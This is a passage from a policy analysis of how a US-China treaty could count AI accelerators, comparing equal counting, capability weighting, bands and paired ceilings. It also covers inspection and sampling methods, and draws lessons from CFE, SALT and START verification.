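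A limit on the number of chips would also loosen faster for the United States than for China. Huawei's 950DT has a lower TPP than the 910C it follows, whereas Nvidia's Rubin has almost four times the TPP of the B200. Epoch AI expects the gap between the two countries' best chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. A treaty signed when the gap was three times would therefore permit a much larger American advantage within a few years, even if neither side increased its number of chips. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations. If it succeeds, the Ascend 970 will come close to the B200 in late 2028, four years after the B200 appeared.

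A weighted ceiling stops this growth only in the quality it measures. Epoch AI's index of hardware for *agentic inference* (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) includes memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Capacity for this work per H100-equivalent therefore rose by about 77 per cent. The index is new and the figure covers a single year, but it suggests that a ceiling in H100-equivalents could loosen quickly for anyone mainly running AI agents.

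### Die, package, rack or system

Under equal counting, a manufacturer gains by putting more into each unit, as missile designers did with MIRVs. The 910C and the B200 each have two computing dies in one package, so counting dies instead of packages would leave the American advantage at three to one. The choice matters more for later chips. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* describes a planned Huawei chip with four dies, which would count as one unit by package and four by die.

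A limit that counts packages would allow chipmakers to put larger dies or more dies in each one, and packages still have plenty of room to grow. A single die can be no larger than about 850 square millimetres, and TSMC plans packages of 5.5 times that area in 2026 and 14 times in 2028, though part of the area is for memory. Huawei depends even more on packaging. Epoch AI says better manufacturing will raise Huawei's transistor density by only about 20 per cent by 2028, so most of the fourfold improvement on its roadmap will have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

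The extreme case is a *wafer-scale* chip. Factories print dies on round silicon wafers, usually 300 millimetres across, and then cut them apart. The American company Cerebras instead leaves most of the wafer in one piece. The largest square that fits on such a wafer covers 45,000 square millimetres, the same area as 53 of the largest ordinary dies. Equal counting would treat a chip of that size as one chip, whether the treaty counted dies or packages.

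Counting dies would favour the country that can make large ones without too many defects. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 per cent of dies work when a process makes them at 137 square millimetres, but only 12 per cent work when the same process makes them at 800. The smaller dies that Huawei now uses would each count as much towards the limit as Nvidia's large ones.

A count of packages, however, would miss dies that a country has not yet packaged. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory then limited how many chips Huawei could finish. Three million unpackaged dies would count as zero, but once Huawei had the memory, it could turn them into 1.5 million 910Cs, more than the whole ceiling in this example.

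The unit could also be a rack, or a whole group of chips that work together over fast links. Huawei's CloudMatrix spreads its 384 910Cs over 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 fits its 72 chips into one. With the weights used above, a CloudMatrix has 292 H100-equivalents and an NVL72 with B200s has 164. The CloudMatrix's successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will have 8,192 chips, with 64 in each rack. The table shows which side would be ahead if both had the same number of units.

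| What counts as one | 910C and B200 | 950DT and Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Die or package | US, 3 times | US, 16 times |
| Rack | US, 9 times | US, 18 times |
| Linked system | China, 1.8 times | China, 7 times |

Counting systems would reverse the American advantage. McGuire calculates that Huawei could make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027 even in his generous scenario, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable racks. If each country were limited to 5,000 systems, China could keep all of its systems, while the United States would have to give up about 98 per cent of those racks. Nvidia would respond by linking more chips together in each system. It already plans a 576-chip system for 2028, and Epoch AI thinks it could connect thousands but has had little reason to.

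Even the number of racks is debatable. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes the CloudMatrix as having 12 racks of Ascend modules. The other four in Epoch AI's total presumably hold the network equipment. If those didn't count, the American advantage per rack would fall from nine times to 6.7 times. The CloudMatrix also draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable system, according to Tom's Hardware. Since it has 1.8 times the computing power, it uses about twice as much electricity per operation.

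A package is probably the most practical of these units, because it is a physical object that owners buy and install whole. A system is the worst unit to count, because an owner can turn two systems into one by connecting them.

### When equal counting would be good enough

A freeze on new types would remove the two largest faults of equal counting. If China could have only 910Cs and the United States only B200s, neither could gain computing power under its ceiling by upgrading its chips. A limit on Iran's IR-1 centrifuges also limited its capacity for the same reason. The treaty could also give the two countries equal computing power by setting ceilings of 1.3 million 910Cs for China and 440,000 B200s for the United States. Inspectors would then only need to count chips, because negotiators would have already applied the weights when setting the ceilings.

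The freeze would create practical problems that the arithmetic leaves out. ChinaTalk lists at least 20 types of accelerator from China alone, so the parties would have to scrap most of them or agree on a weight for each. China might also be unable to keep making its permitted type. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found that the 910C used dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. China would probably insist on replacing the 910C with the 950DT, which American negotiators could accept fairly easily because it has a lower TPP. Stopping Nvidia from supplying better chips to its largest market would be a much larger concession.

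Some loosening could be tolerable in a short agreement. If, during a one-year treaty, each country replaced a quarter of its chips with ones 42 to 72 per cent better, its computing power would rise by 10 to 18 per cent. That might do less harm than a long argument over weights. But chip performance improves in jumps. If the United States replaced a quarter of its B200s with Rubins during that year, its computing power would rise by 72 per cent. A one-year count would therefore work much better between chip generations than in 2027, when Nvidia expects to be selling Rubin in large numbers.

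The case for equal counting is strongest when a treaty doesn't try to balance computing power. In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors track every accelerator from the factory to a monitored data centre, and other measures control what the chips do there. Counting the chips is a way to check the records. The count should equal the number registered at the start, plus chips since produced or imported, minus those exported or destroyed. If the records list one million chips and inspectors find 999,000, they know that 1,000 are missing without rating any of them. They would need weights only to judge how much the loss matters, since 1,000 missing 910Bs have the computing power of about 340 H100s and 1,000 missing Rubins have that of 8,850.

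## What inspectors must establish under each rule

Inspectors may have to count the chips, identify the type of each, and measure what each type can do. Capability weighting requires more of this work than equal counting. A missing chip matters under either rule, but a mislabelled one matters less under equal counting because every chip counts as one.

| Task | Equal counting | Weighting by type |
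|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | Yes | Yes |
| Identify each chip | Only as inside or outside the category | As a particular type |
| Measure speed | Only for types near the category's threshold | Once for every type |

Under capability weighting, inspectors would need one agreed rating for each chip model and evidence of which model each chip is, so they would not have to test every chip. For the 650,000 Ascend 910Cs that ChinaTalk lists in China, they would need a single 910C rating and evidence that the chips are 910Cs.

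### Tanks, silos and missile tests

CFE inspectors identified tanks by type even though each tank counted as one. The treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* gave them only the access they needed to confirm "visually their number and type, model or version". A team of up to nine people could bring binoculars, cameras, tape measures and torches. The team gave at least 36 hours' notice of its arrival but named the first site only after it arrived. At the site, the hosts told the team what equipment was there and explained any difference from their last declared figures.

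Identifying types made the count harder to fake. If a base had declared 30 T-72s and 10 T-55s, and inspectors found 40 T-72s, they knew tanks had been moved, even though the total was right.

The inspectors did not measure how good the tanks were. They could use a tape measure to settle ambiguities and have hatches opened to check that a vehicle had no room for an infantry squad, but the hosts could cover sensitive equipment. Each state was responsible for the accuracy of the gun calibres and unladen weights it declared for its tanks. For combat aircraft, the list of types reposted by the Federation of American Scientists required only names.

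Inspectors saw only some of the sites. Each state had to accept inspections of up to 20 per cent of its declared units and depots in the treaty's first 120 days, 10 per cent a year during the three years of reductions, 20 per cent in the 120 days after that, and 15 per cent a year from then on. The State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* explains that the quota was lower during the reductions because inspectors could also watch equipment being destroyed, which had no quota. Inspectors could ask to search undeclared areas of up to 65 square kilometres, but the host could refuse. Satellites also monitored forces in the treaty area, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022).

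When inspectors counted tanks, the hosts could keep them out of any room whose only entrances were personnel doors no more than two metres wide, because a tank could not fit through them. A server fits through an ordinary office door, so inspectors looking for chips could not rule out rooms this way.

Under SALT, each side counted the other's silos by satellite and used flight tests to identify which types of missile carried MIRVs. Under START I, flight tests were also used to measure throw-weight. Each side could watch the other's missile tests from outside the country, whereas a chip can run at full speed in a closed room without anyone outside learning how fast it is. Measuring capability therefore requires more cooperation for chips than for missiles, although testing a chip costs much less.

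### Inspecting a data centre

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an inspection designed for American export controls, and a treaty could use the same steps. The owner first sends the inspectors an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and shipping and receiving logs. The inspectors then visit, check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, and compare the inventory with records from outside the data centre. They photograph the equipment and report any discrepancies.

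Inspectors should sample in both directions. They can find missing chips by picking serial numbers from the inventory and looking for the matching chips. To find chips that aren't listed, they have to pick chips from the racks and look for them in the inventory.

Serial numbers alone can mislead even an inspector who only needs to count chips. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the allegations, the scheme used non-working replica servers with labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who counted the replicas would have overstated the number of working chips on site.

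Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming with *cryptographic attestation*. Modern AI chips contain a secret key. An inspector can send a chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key. The inspector then checks the signature against the maker's records. If those records link each key to a model, the same check identifies the chip's type. Inspectors who do this to rule out replicas have then done most of what weighting by type requires.

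Under a treaty that counts packages, inspectors can open a server and count them. If the treaty counts dies, they must also know how many dies each package holds, which they could learn by opening or X-raying one example of each type of package. Software can help them recognise the type. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a program that times how long each of a chip's cores takes to read different parts of its memory. An old Nvidia V100 has 80 active cores with no clear division between them. The H200's 132 cores fall into two groups of 66, and the B200's 148 into two groups of 74.

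On both the H200 and the B200, a core takes about 30 clock cycles longer to reach memory on the other core group's side. The H200's two groups share one die, while the B200's are on separate dies, so inspectors cannot tell how many dies a chip has from this delay alone. If they recognise the whole pattern as a B200's, however, they will know that the chip has two.

A laboratory would rate each type of chip by measuring the total processing performance (TPP) of a few samples, much as American export rules already require for chips bound for China. A few should be enough if the maker builds all chips of that type to the same specification, but the inspectors should choose which ones to test.

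### What defeats identification

Weighting gives owners a reason to declare strong chips as weaker ones. An H100 declared as an H20 would count as 0.15 instead of 1. Under equal counting, the owner would gain nothing from this lie if both types are in the counted category. Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone could strip the identifier from one chip and attach it to another.

A test based on rounding errors would be harder to defeat by relabeling a chip. Chips can store only so many digits, so small errors build up during a long calculation. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes using these errors to identify a chip's model, because they are the same for every chip of one model and differ between models. A chip's weight depends on its model, so inspectors would not need to identify the individual chip. But an H20 and an H100 have closely related designs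 and might produce the same errors, in which case inspectors would have to count active cores instead.

Identifying individual chips matters for a different fraud, in which an owner shows inspectors the same chips at two sites. Alpay and Alpay found that one chip's pattern of delays stayed almost unchanged during six hours at full load. However, they compared chips of different models, and they rely on earlier research for the claim that chips of the same model can be told apart.

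Disabled cores are harder to deal with because the chip's label may be accurate. Suppose the slowest version of Huawei's Ascend 950DT is the same silicon as the fastest, with eight of its 36 main cores switched off. Its weight would be 0.43 instead of 0.55, and an owner who could switch the cores back on would gain about 12,000 H100-equivalents from every 100,000 chips. Inspectors can count the cores that are working on the day, but they can't tell from that count whether the others could be switched on later.

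The CFE Treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* required states to destroy tanks so thoroughly that nobody could restore them for military use. A state that chose to cut up a tank had to sever its gun barrel within 100 millimetres of the breech ring, among other cuts. A compute treaty could likewise exclude a disabled core from its count only if the maker had physically destroyed the core or its connections. It would count every other core as working, much as SALT II counted a missile as MIRVed if its type had ever flown with MIRVs.

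*Firmware*, the built-in software that controls a chip, can also change the chip's speed. If a chip runs at 1.4 billion cycles a second during the test and 1.8 billion afterwards, its speed rises by 29 per cent while its cores and serial number stay the same. Alpay and Alpay's program would be a poor way to detect this, because it measures delays in cycles and does not prove that the firmware is genuine. The parties could instead rate each type of chip at the highest speed its hardware can sustain, and inspectors could load an agreed firmware version before the test. Either method would need some help from the chip's maker.

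### Miscounting and misrating

In the weighted total T = Σ wᵢnᵢ, let Δnᵢ be the error in the number of chips of type i, and Δwᵢ the error in that type's weight. The error in the total is then

ΔT ≈ Σ wᵢΔnᵢ + Σ nᵢΔwᵢ

The first sum is the effect of miscounting and the second is the effect of misrating. The formula is approximate because it omits the product of the two errors, which is small when both are small.

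Take a country with 100,000 B200s, each with a true weight of 2.28, so that the correct total is 228,000 H100-equivalents.

| Error | Effect on the total | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors miss 2% of the chips | −4,560 | 2% |
| The agreed weight is 20% too low | −45,600 | 20% |
| Both, by the formula | −50,160 | 22% |
| Both, calculated exactly | −49,248 | 21.6% |

A 20 per cent misrating causes ten times as large an error here as a 2 per cent undercount. In a mixed fleet where B200s made up only a tenth of the country's computing power, the same misrating would change the total by 2 per cent. If the treaty underrated both countries' chips by 20 per cent, the balance between them would not change, but each could have 25 per cent more computing power than the ceiling was meant to allow.

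The formula also covers mislabelling, which raises the count of one chip type and lowers the count of another. If a country declares 1,000 H100s as H20s, the total number of chips is still correct, but the weighted total is 850 too low.

Undercounting chips can also do more political harm to a treaty than misrating them, even when the error is smaller. Both governments know the agreed weights before they sign, so one that thinks a weight is 20 per cent too low can refuse the deal or ask for something in return. But it may never learn about chips that the other side has hidden.

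Equal counting leaves inspectors no weights to check, but it gives a B200 a weight of 1 instead of 2.28, an error of 56 per cent. If the parties care about computing power, they have accepted a much larger error than a laboratory would be likely to make in rating the chip.

The undercount may also be larger than 2 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data in which about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, a sixth of the world total, belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. They conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. At the start of a treaty, before governments had traced these chips, the undercount could easily do as much damage as a disagreement over weights.

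### How many chips to check

Suppose a fraction p of the entries in an inventory are false, and inspectors check k entries at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − p of finding nothing wrong, so the chance that they find at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 5 per cent of the entries in an inventory are false, 59 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If 1 per cent are false, it takes about 300. The length of the inventory hardly matters as long as it is much longer than the sample, so inspectors do not need a much larger sample for a country with a million chips than for one with 100,000.

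ChinaTalk lists about 1.5 million H20s in China. If 5 per cent of those were really H100s, the weighted total would understate China's computing power by about 64,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 5 per cent of the computing power on ChinaTalk's list. Inspectors could expect to discover this by testing 59 of the declared H20s. To find a 1 per cent substitution, which would hide about 13,000 H100-equivalents, they would have to test about 300.

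These figures assume that the test always recognises a false entry. If it misses half of them, inspectors need 119 checks instead of 59 to find a 5 per cent misdeclaration. The formula also assumes that inspectors can sample from the whole national inventory. If all the false entries are in one of 100 data centres and inspectors visit 15 at random, they have only a 15 per cent chance of visiting that one, however many chips they test at each.

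But 300 chips chosen from a national inventory might be in 300 different buildings, so Avellar and Grunewald propose sending the chips to the inspectors. Under their scheme, the US government would choose serial numbers at random, and the owners would have 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. A treaty would need offices that both sides trusted, but the burden on owners should be small. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s in which operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. Requesting 300 of 1.5 million H20s would affect 0.02 per cent.

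Returned chips would also help with weighting, because a laboratory could test their speed as well as confirm that they exist. The staff receiving them would still have to check for replicas and swapped serial numbers.

Inspectors cannot use samples from an inventory to find chips that the owner left off it. They need factory records, customs data, satellites and informants to find those chips, whichever counting rule the treaty uses.

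### What is feasible now

Physical inspection is the most developed option. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that countries with the political will could already declare their data centres, keep a registry of chips, and let inspectors check random samples. Tracking new chips would be easier than finding old ones, because fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as established and highly effective but intrusive, and video inspections as cheaper but less effective. A live video could be an AI-generated fake, so they recommend that inspectors ask staff to do unpredictable things, such as open a particular rack.

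Avellar and Grunewald think random returns could be ready in about a year, and so could checking a chip's location by how quickly it answers a signal. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip between a server and a chip takes 0.79 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 79 kilometres of the server. Alpay and Alpay used 168 such measurements to place a rented B200 within 44 kilometres of its declared data centre. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method works only for chips that are switched on and connected, so it would not help inspectors count chips in a warehouse.

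Location checks also depend on the chip's secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could have another device respond in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against the most capable governments. They estimated that better-protected chips were at least two years away. This weakness matters more for a treaty than for export controls, because the party cheating could be a government with its own chip industry.

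Methods for identifying chip types by software are still experimental. Alpay and Alpay tested five rented Nvidia chips and acknowledge that an owner with physical control can refuse to run their program. Inspectors would need similar patterns for Huawei's chips before they could use the method in China.

The more pessimistic findings mostly concern a harder problem, which is verifying what chips are doing. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries could not yet verify rules about the computations inside data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise expects states to be able to circumvent monitoring devices in or attached to chips until research advances. A ceiling on chips requires inspectors to know only how many there are and, under weighting, what type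 they are. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also describes an unsolved problem that affects weighting. Researchers can't yet reliably check whether a scanned chip matches its published design, so a maker might hide extra capacity in it.

Finding undeclared chips is the weakest part of any such treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues expect supply-chain records to help, because even secret government projects have probably bought chips through traceable channels. They also note that governments can share electricity data more easily than most intelligence, and that inspectors could visit any building that used an unusual amount of power.

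### How much simpler is equal counting?

Under equal counting, owners have no reason to lie about a chip's type unless the lie takes it out of the counted category, so most disguised, throttled or partly disabled chips would not distort the count. Equal counting is also less intrusive, because inspectors could count chips in a switched-off rack. Measuring capability by running a test program on a working machine may alarm an owner who keeps military or commercial secrets there. Sending sample chips to a laboratory would reduce this problem but not remove it, because inspectors must still identify the chips that stay behind.

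Equal counting's advantage for inspectors shrinks once owners start to cheat. Under either rule, inspectors who worry about replicas have to switch chips on, and they have to test the speed of chips near the edge of the category. If the treaty also freezes the types each country may use, as the Iran deal did with centrifuges, inspectors have to identify each chip's type even though every chip counts as one.

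Capability weighting would add a modest amount of laboratory work. ChinaTalk lists at least 20 Chinese types of accelerator, so testing ten chips of each would mean about 200 tests, fewer than the 300 checks needed to find a 1 per cent misdeclaration. New types and firmware would add more tests each year, but most of the inspectors' effort would still go into finding and counting chips. Simplicity is therefore a better argument for equal counting when negotiators cannot agree on weights than when they have agreed and worry only about checking them.

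## Rules between equal counting and full weighting

Negotiators who can't agree on a weight for every type of chip could still do more than count all chips equally. They could cap the strongest chips separately, sort chips into a few broad bands, freeze the permitted types, or set separate ceilings on the number of chips and their total computing power. All four rules require agreement on fewer ratings than full weighting does.

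### The same two fleets under each rule

Suppose again that China has one million Ascend 910Cs, each with a weight of 0.76, and the United States has one million B200s, each with a weight of 2.28.

With a sublimit, each country might be allowed one million chips, with no more than 250,000 rated above one H100. China would keep its whole fleet. The United States would have to give up 750,000 B200s, which would leave it with 570,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than China. It could then replace them with H200s, which rate exactly one H100 each, and reach 1.32 million H100-equivalents. The parties would only have to agree on whether each type of chip rates above one H100.

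START I had several sublimits of this kind, and New START dropped them. Pifer (2010), in *New START*, explains that neither side still felt a need to shape the other's forces, and that the heavy missiles behind one sublimit were ageing and due to be retired soon. A sublimit on strong chips, by contrast, would become more important with time, because almost every new American chip would be above the line.

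With rating bands, a chip rated below 0.75 might count as 0.5 units, one rated from 0.75 up to 1.5 as 1, one from 1.5 up to 3 as 2, and one rated 3 or higher as 4. The 910C would then count as 1 and the B200 as 2. Under a ceiling of one million units, China would keep all its chips and the United States would keep half of its chips.

A freeze on types leaves the American advantage at three to one but stops it from growing. The parties could soften the freeze as SALT II did, by letting each side introduce one new type within a cap, such as a rating no higher than 2.28. China could use this allowance for the planned Ascend 970, and a million of those would bring it almost level with the United States.

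The last rule caps each side at one million chips and at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. China reaches the first cap with one million 910Cs, and the United States reaches the second with 658,000 B200s. START I worked the same way. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and to 6,000 warheads (US State Department, *START Treaty*), so a force averaging more than 3.75 warheads per missile or bomber would reach the warhead limit first. The draft by Scher and colleagues also uses two measures, requiring monitoring of any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory.

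The last column of the table shows the American advantage if both countries switch to their newest chips, the Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's Rubin.

| Rule | Chips China may hold | Chips the US may hold | China, H100-equivalents | US, H100-equivalents | US advantage | US advantage, newest chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 760,000 | 2,280,000 | 3.0 times | 16 times |
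| Sublimit of 250,000 strong chips | 1,000,000 | 250,000 B200s, 750,000 H200s | 760,000 | 1,320,000 | 1.7 times | 5.4 times |
| Four bands, one million units | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 760,000 | 1,140,000 | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| Frozen types | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 760,000 | 2,280,000 | 3.0 times | Not allowed |
| Paired ceilings | 1,000,000 | 658,000 | 760,000 | 1,500,000 | 2.0 times | 2.7 times |
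| Full weighting, one million H100-equivalents | 1,316,000 | 439,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | None | None |

The bands work less well for the newest chips because the top band has no upper limit. A Rubin is rated 8.85 but counts as 4 units, and a chip twice as fast would also count as 4, so the strongest chips are again counted equally. A fifth band, counting chips rated from 6 to 12 as 8 units, would remove almost all of the American advantage in the last column.

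Paired ceilings also spare the parties from having to agree on a weight for every chip. China's million 910Cs stay far below the second ceiling of 1.5 million H100-equivalents whether each rates 0.6 or 0.8. The parties need to agree on weights only for chips that rate above about 1.5, because a million of those would reach that ceiling. China can also close the gap by making better chips, while the United States can widen it only in qualities that the rating leaves out. American negotiators might object that the chip ceiling restrains only China, and Chinese negotiators might object that the computing ceiling restrains only the United States until China catches up.

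### What happens at the edge of a band

The 910C rates 0.76, just above the cutoff of 0.75. If it rated 0.74, it would count as 0.5 instead of 1, and China could have two million of them, equivalent to 1.48 million H100s. A change of less than 3 per cent in one rating would turn an American advantage of 1.5 times into a Chinese advantage of 1.3 times.

The evidence would allow the 910C to be placed in either band. Its rated speed puts it in the higher band, but DeepSeek's figure of 0.6 would put it in the lower one. *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*, from Tom's Hardware, describes that figure as the chip's performance in running models. China would argue for the measured figure, although Huawei would prefer the higher one in any other setting.

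If China lost the argument, Huawei could slow the chip by 3 per cent. Nvidia would have a similar incentive. Its B300 rates 3.41 by its highest TPP and so counts as 4, which would let the United States hold 250,000 B300s, equivalent to about 850,000 H100s. If Nvidia slowed the chip by 12 per cent, to a rating of 2.99, it would count as 2. The United States could then hold 500,000 of the slower chips, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, and have 75 per cent more computing power. Nvidia's H20, which scores just under an export-control threshold, suggests that chipmakers would take such opportunities.

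Narrower bands make the jump between bands smaller, but they put more chips near an edge. Suppose the treaty covers 20 types of chip, spaced evenly in proportional terms from the H20's 0.15 to Rubin's 8.85. Suppose also that each side's rating of a chip can be up to 10 per cent above or below an agreed middle figure. A type is in dispute if a band edge falls within that range.

| Value of each band relative to the one below | Bands needed | Rise in a chip's count at an edge | Types in dispute, out of 20 |
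|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 | 100% | 6 |
| 1.41 times | 12 | 41% | 12 |
| 1.2 times | 23 | 20% | 20 |
| 1.1 times | 43 | 10% | 20 |

With the widest bands, negotiators have six arguments, each over a factor of two. Narrowing the bands to a fifth apart makes each argument matter much less, but negotiators then have one about every type. They also have more bands than types, so they might as well give each type its own weight.

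Wide bands settle some arguments. The slowest and fastest versions of the 950DT rate 0.43 and 0.55, and both count as 0.5, so inspectors would not need to tell them apart. Negotiators can also put the edges in gaps between existing chips. An edge at 1.5 is far from both the H200 and the B200. Moving the edge at 0.75 down to 0.65 would take it further from the 910C, though DeepSeek's figure of 0.6 would still fall below it. This helps only with existing chips, because engineers designing new ones would know where the edges were.

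### A weight both sides knew to be wrong

New START counted a heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The official American *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that counting the weapons on board, as the treaty did for missiles, would have given every bomber a count of zero, because neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers. The negotiators chose one as a compromise between counting zero and counting the weapons stored at or near the bomber's base. Pifer calls the rule "somewhat arbitrary".

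A low number was also acceptable because Russia refused bunker inspections and bombers were believed to be stabilising. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) adds that counting one weapon per bomber overstates the number deployed if only weapons on an aircraft qualify, but greatly understates it if weapons stored at an active bomber base qualify too.

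The Federation of American Scientists took the second view. It noted that the American and Russian warheads left out of the count outnumbered the combined arsenals of Britain, China, France, India, Israel and Pakistan. It asked why the parties, if they had to choose an arbitrary number, had not chosen 10, as in START I, or 12, a mid-range load for the two countries' bombers. It added that either side could use the room saved under the warhead limit by this way of counting bombers to deploy more missile warheads, since New START had no sublimits.

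Critics on the right made a similar case. The Hudson Institute noted that the United States had 44 nuclear-capable B-52s and 16 B-2s. Counted as one warhead each, those 60 bombers would leave room for 1,490 missile warheads under the ceiling of 1,550. If each B-52 carried 20 weapons, the American total would be 2,370 even before counting any weapons on the B-2s, more than the 2,200 the previous treaty allowed. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* argued that if Russia exploited this and other gaps, the treaty would set no actual limit on its warheads.

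The bomber rule alone could not have had that effect, because each bomber also counted toward the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A Russian bomber can carry up to 16 weapons but counted as only one, so Russia would have needed about 67 more bombers to add 1,000 uncounted weapons. It had 36 at Engels, one of its main bomber bases. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation told the critics that neither side was likely to gain a strategic advantage from the rule, and later added that if either did, it would be the United States, which had more nuclear-capable bombers. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2010), a blog on Russia's arsenal, also doubted that Russia had gained much. The rule remained in place until the treaty expired in February 2026, after 15 years in force, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

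The error was tolerable partly because bombers are expensive and slow to build, and each side could see how many the other had. But a country could buy several hundred thousand chips of an underrated type within a year. A deliberately rough weight would therefore be safest for chips that are no longer made. China has about 1.2 million accelerators from smaller Chinese makers, equivalent to 204,000 H100s by ChinaTalk's figures. If a treaty gave each of these existing chips a weight of 0.2, they would count as 239,000. The error would be less than 3 per cent of China's total, and the parties would avoid arguing about some 20 separate ratings.

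### Revising the weights

START I fixed the number of warheads attributed to each existing type of missile when the parties signed it. A side could later claim a lower number, but it could take no more than 1,250 warheads off its total and, for most types, no more than four off each missile. For the larger reductions, it had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and fit a new one, so that it could not easily put them back.

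These weights came to differ greatly from the number of warheads the missiles carried. According to Pifer, the last data exchange, in July 2009, attributed more than 5,900 warheads to the United States, which had deployed about 2,200. It attributed almost 3,900 to Russia, which had probably deployed 2,600 to 2,700. The treaty's weights therefore put the United States 50 per cent ahead of Russia, although it had probably deployed fewer warheads.

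Some people still preferred START I's weights. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* argued that a country has not really reduced its arsenal if it takes warheads off its missiles but can put them back. By that standard, the weights were correct because they measured what the missiles could carry.

TPP also rates what a chip could do, so better software does not change it. If the parties fixed TPP-based weights for the treaty's life, the side whose software improved faster, probably China, would gain. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's less mature software could improve, because Chinese AI companies are short of computing power and have strong reasons to help fix it. A 910C that delivered 30 per cent more useful work after a software update would keep its weight of 0.76.

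Regular revision would correct this, but its effect depends on what happens when the parties disagree. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately change some limits, including the 16-H100 limit on unmonitored clusters, if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto. If weights were revised this way, either country could restore an old weight that favored it by vetoing the new one.

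Under the four bands, for example, the United States could have 250,000 Rubins. A revision that counted each as 8 would cut this to 125,000, so American negotiators would have good reason to delay it by asking for further study. Even without deliberate delay, a top band revised every two years could be out of date by a factor of two or three before each revision, because the best chips have improved by 42 to 72 per cent a year.

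A formula for new types avoids most of this, because a new chip gets its weight as soon as a laboratory measures it. START I had formulas for new missiles, but they did not cover every design. If a missile had a fundamentally new front section, the parties had to agree on whether its throw-weight should set a minimum warhead count. Until they did, the missile counted as carrying the largest number of warheads its owner had tested on it. The owner could therefore gain by testing it with only a few warheads and delaying agreement, so the treaty allowed each side no more than two such types.

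A compute treaty could reverse that incentive by giving an unmeasured chip a high provisional weight. Suppose the ceiling is one million H100-equivalents. If a Rubin provisionally counted the same as a B200, the United States could deploy 439,000 of them, with an actual capacity of 3.9 million H100-equivalents, while the talks continued. If each Rubin counted as 10 H100-equivalents, the United States could deploy only 100,000 and would want the measurement finished quickly. China might then delay instead, so the treaty would also need a deadline after which the laboratory's figure applied automatically.

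### Unequal ceilings in place of weights

If the types are frozen, the parties can avoid stating any weights by giving each country a different ceiling. START I did something like this with bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles. Each of the first 150 American bombers counted as ten warheads, and each of the first 180 Soviet bombers counted as eight. Any additional bomber counted as one warhead for each cruise missile it was equipped to carry. These allowances came to 1,500 American and 1,440 Soviet warheads, so the larger Soviet quota nearly made up for the lower weight. The London Naval Treaty similarly gave Britain more light cruisers and the United States more heavy ones.

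For chips, American negotiators could cite Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress shows how China is rebuilding an AI*, which reports Huawei's claim that the 910C performs 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That speed gives the 910C a weight of 0.79 and makes one B200 equal to 2.9 910Cs. Chinese negotiators could use DeepSeek's figure of 0.6, which makes one B200 equal to 3.8. The two governments might settle on ceilings of 1.4 million 910Cs for China and 425,000 B200s for the United States, a ratio of about 3.3. The United States would then have 12 per cent less computing power than China by the American figure, while China would have 13 per cent less than the United States by the Chinese figure. Each government would have made a modest concession without having to endorse the other's rating.

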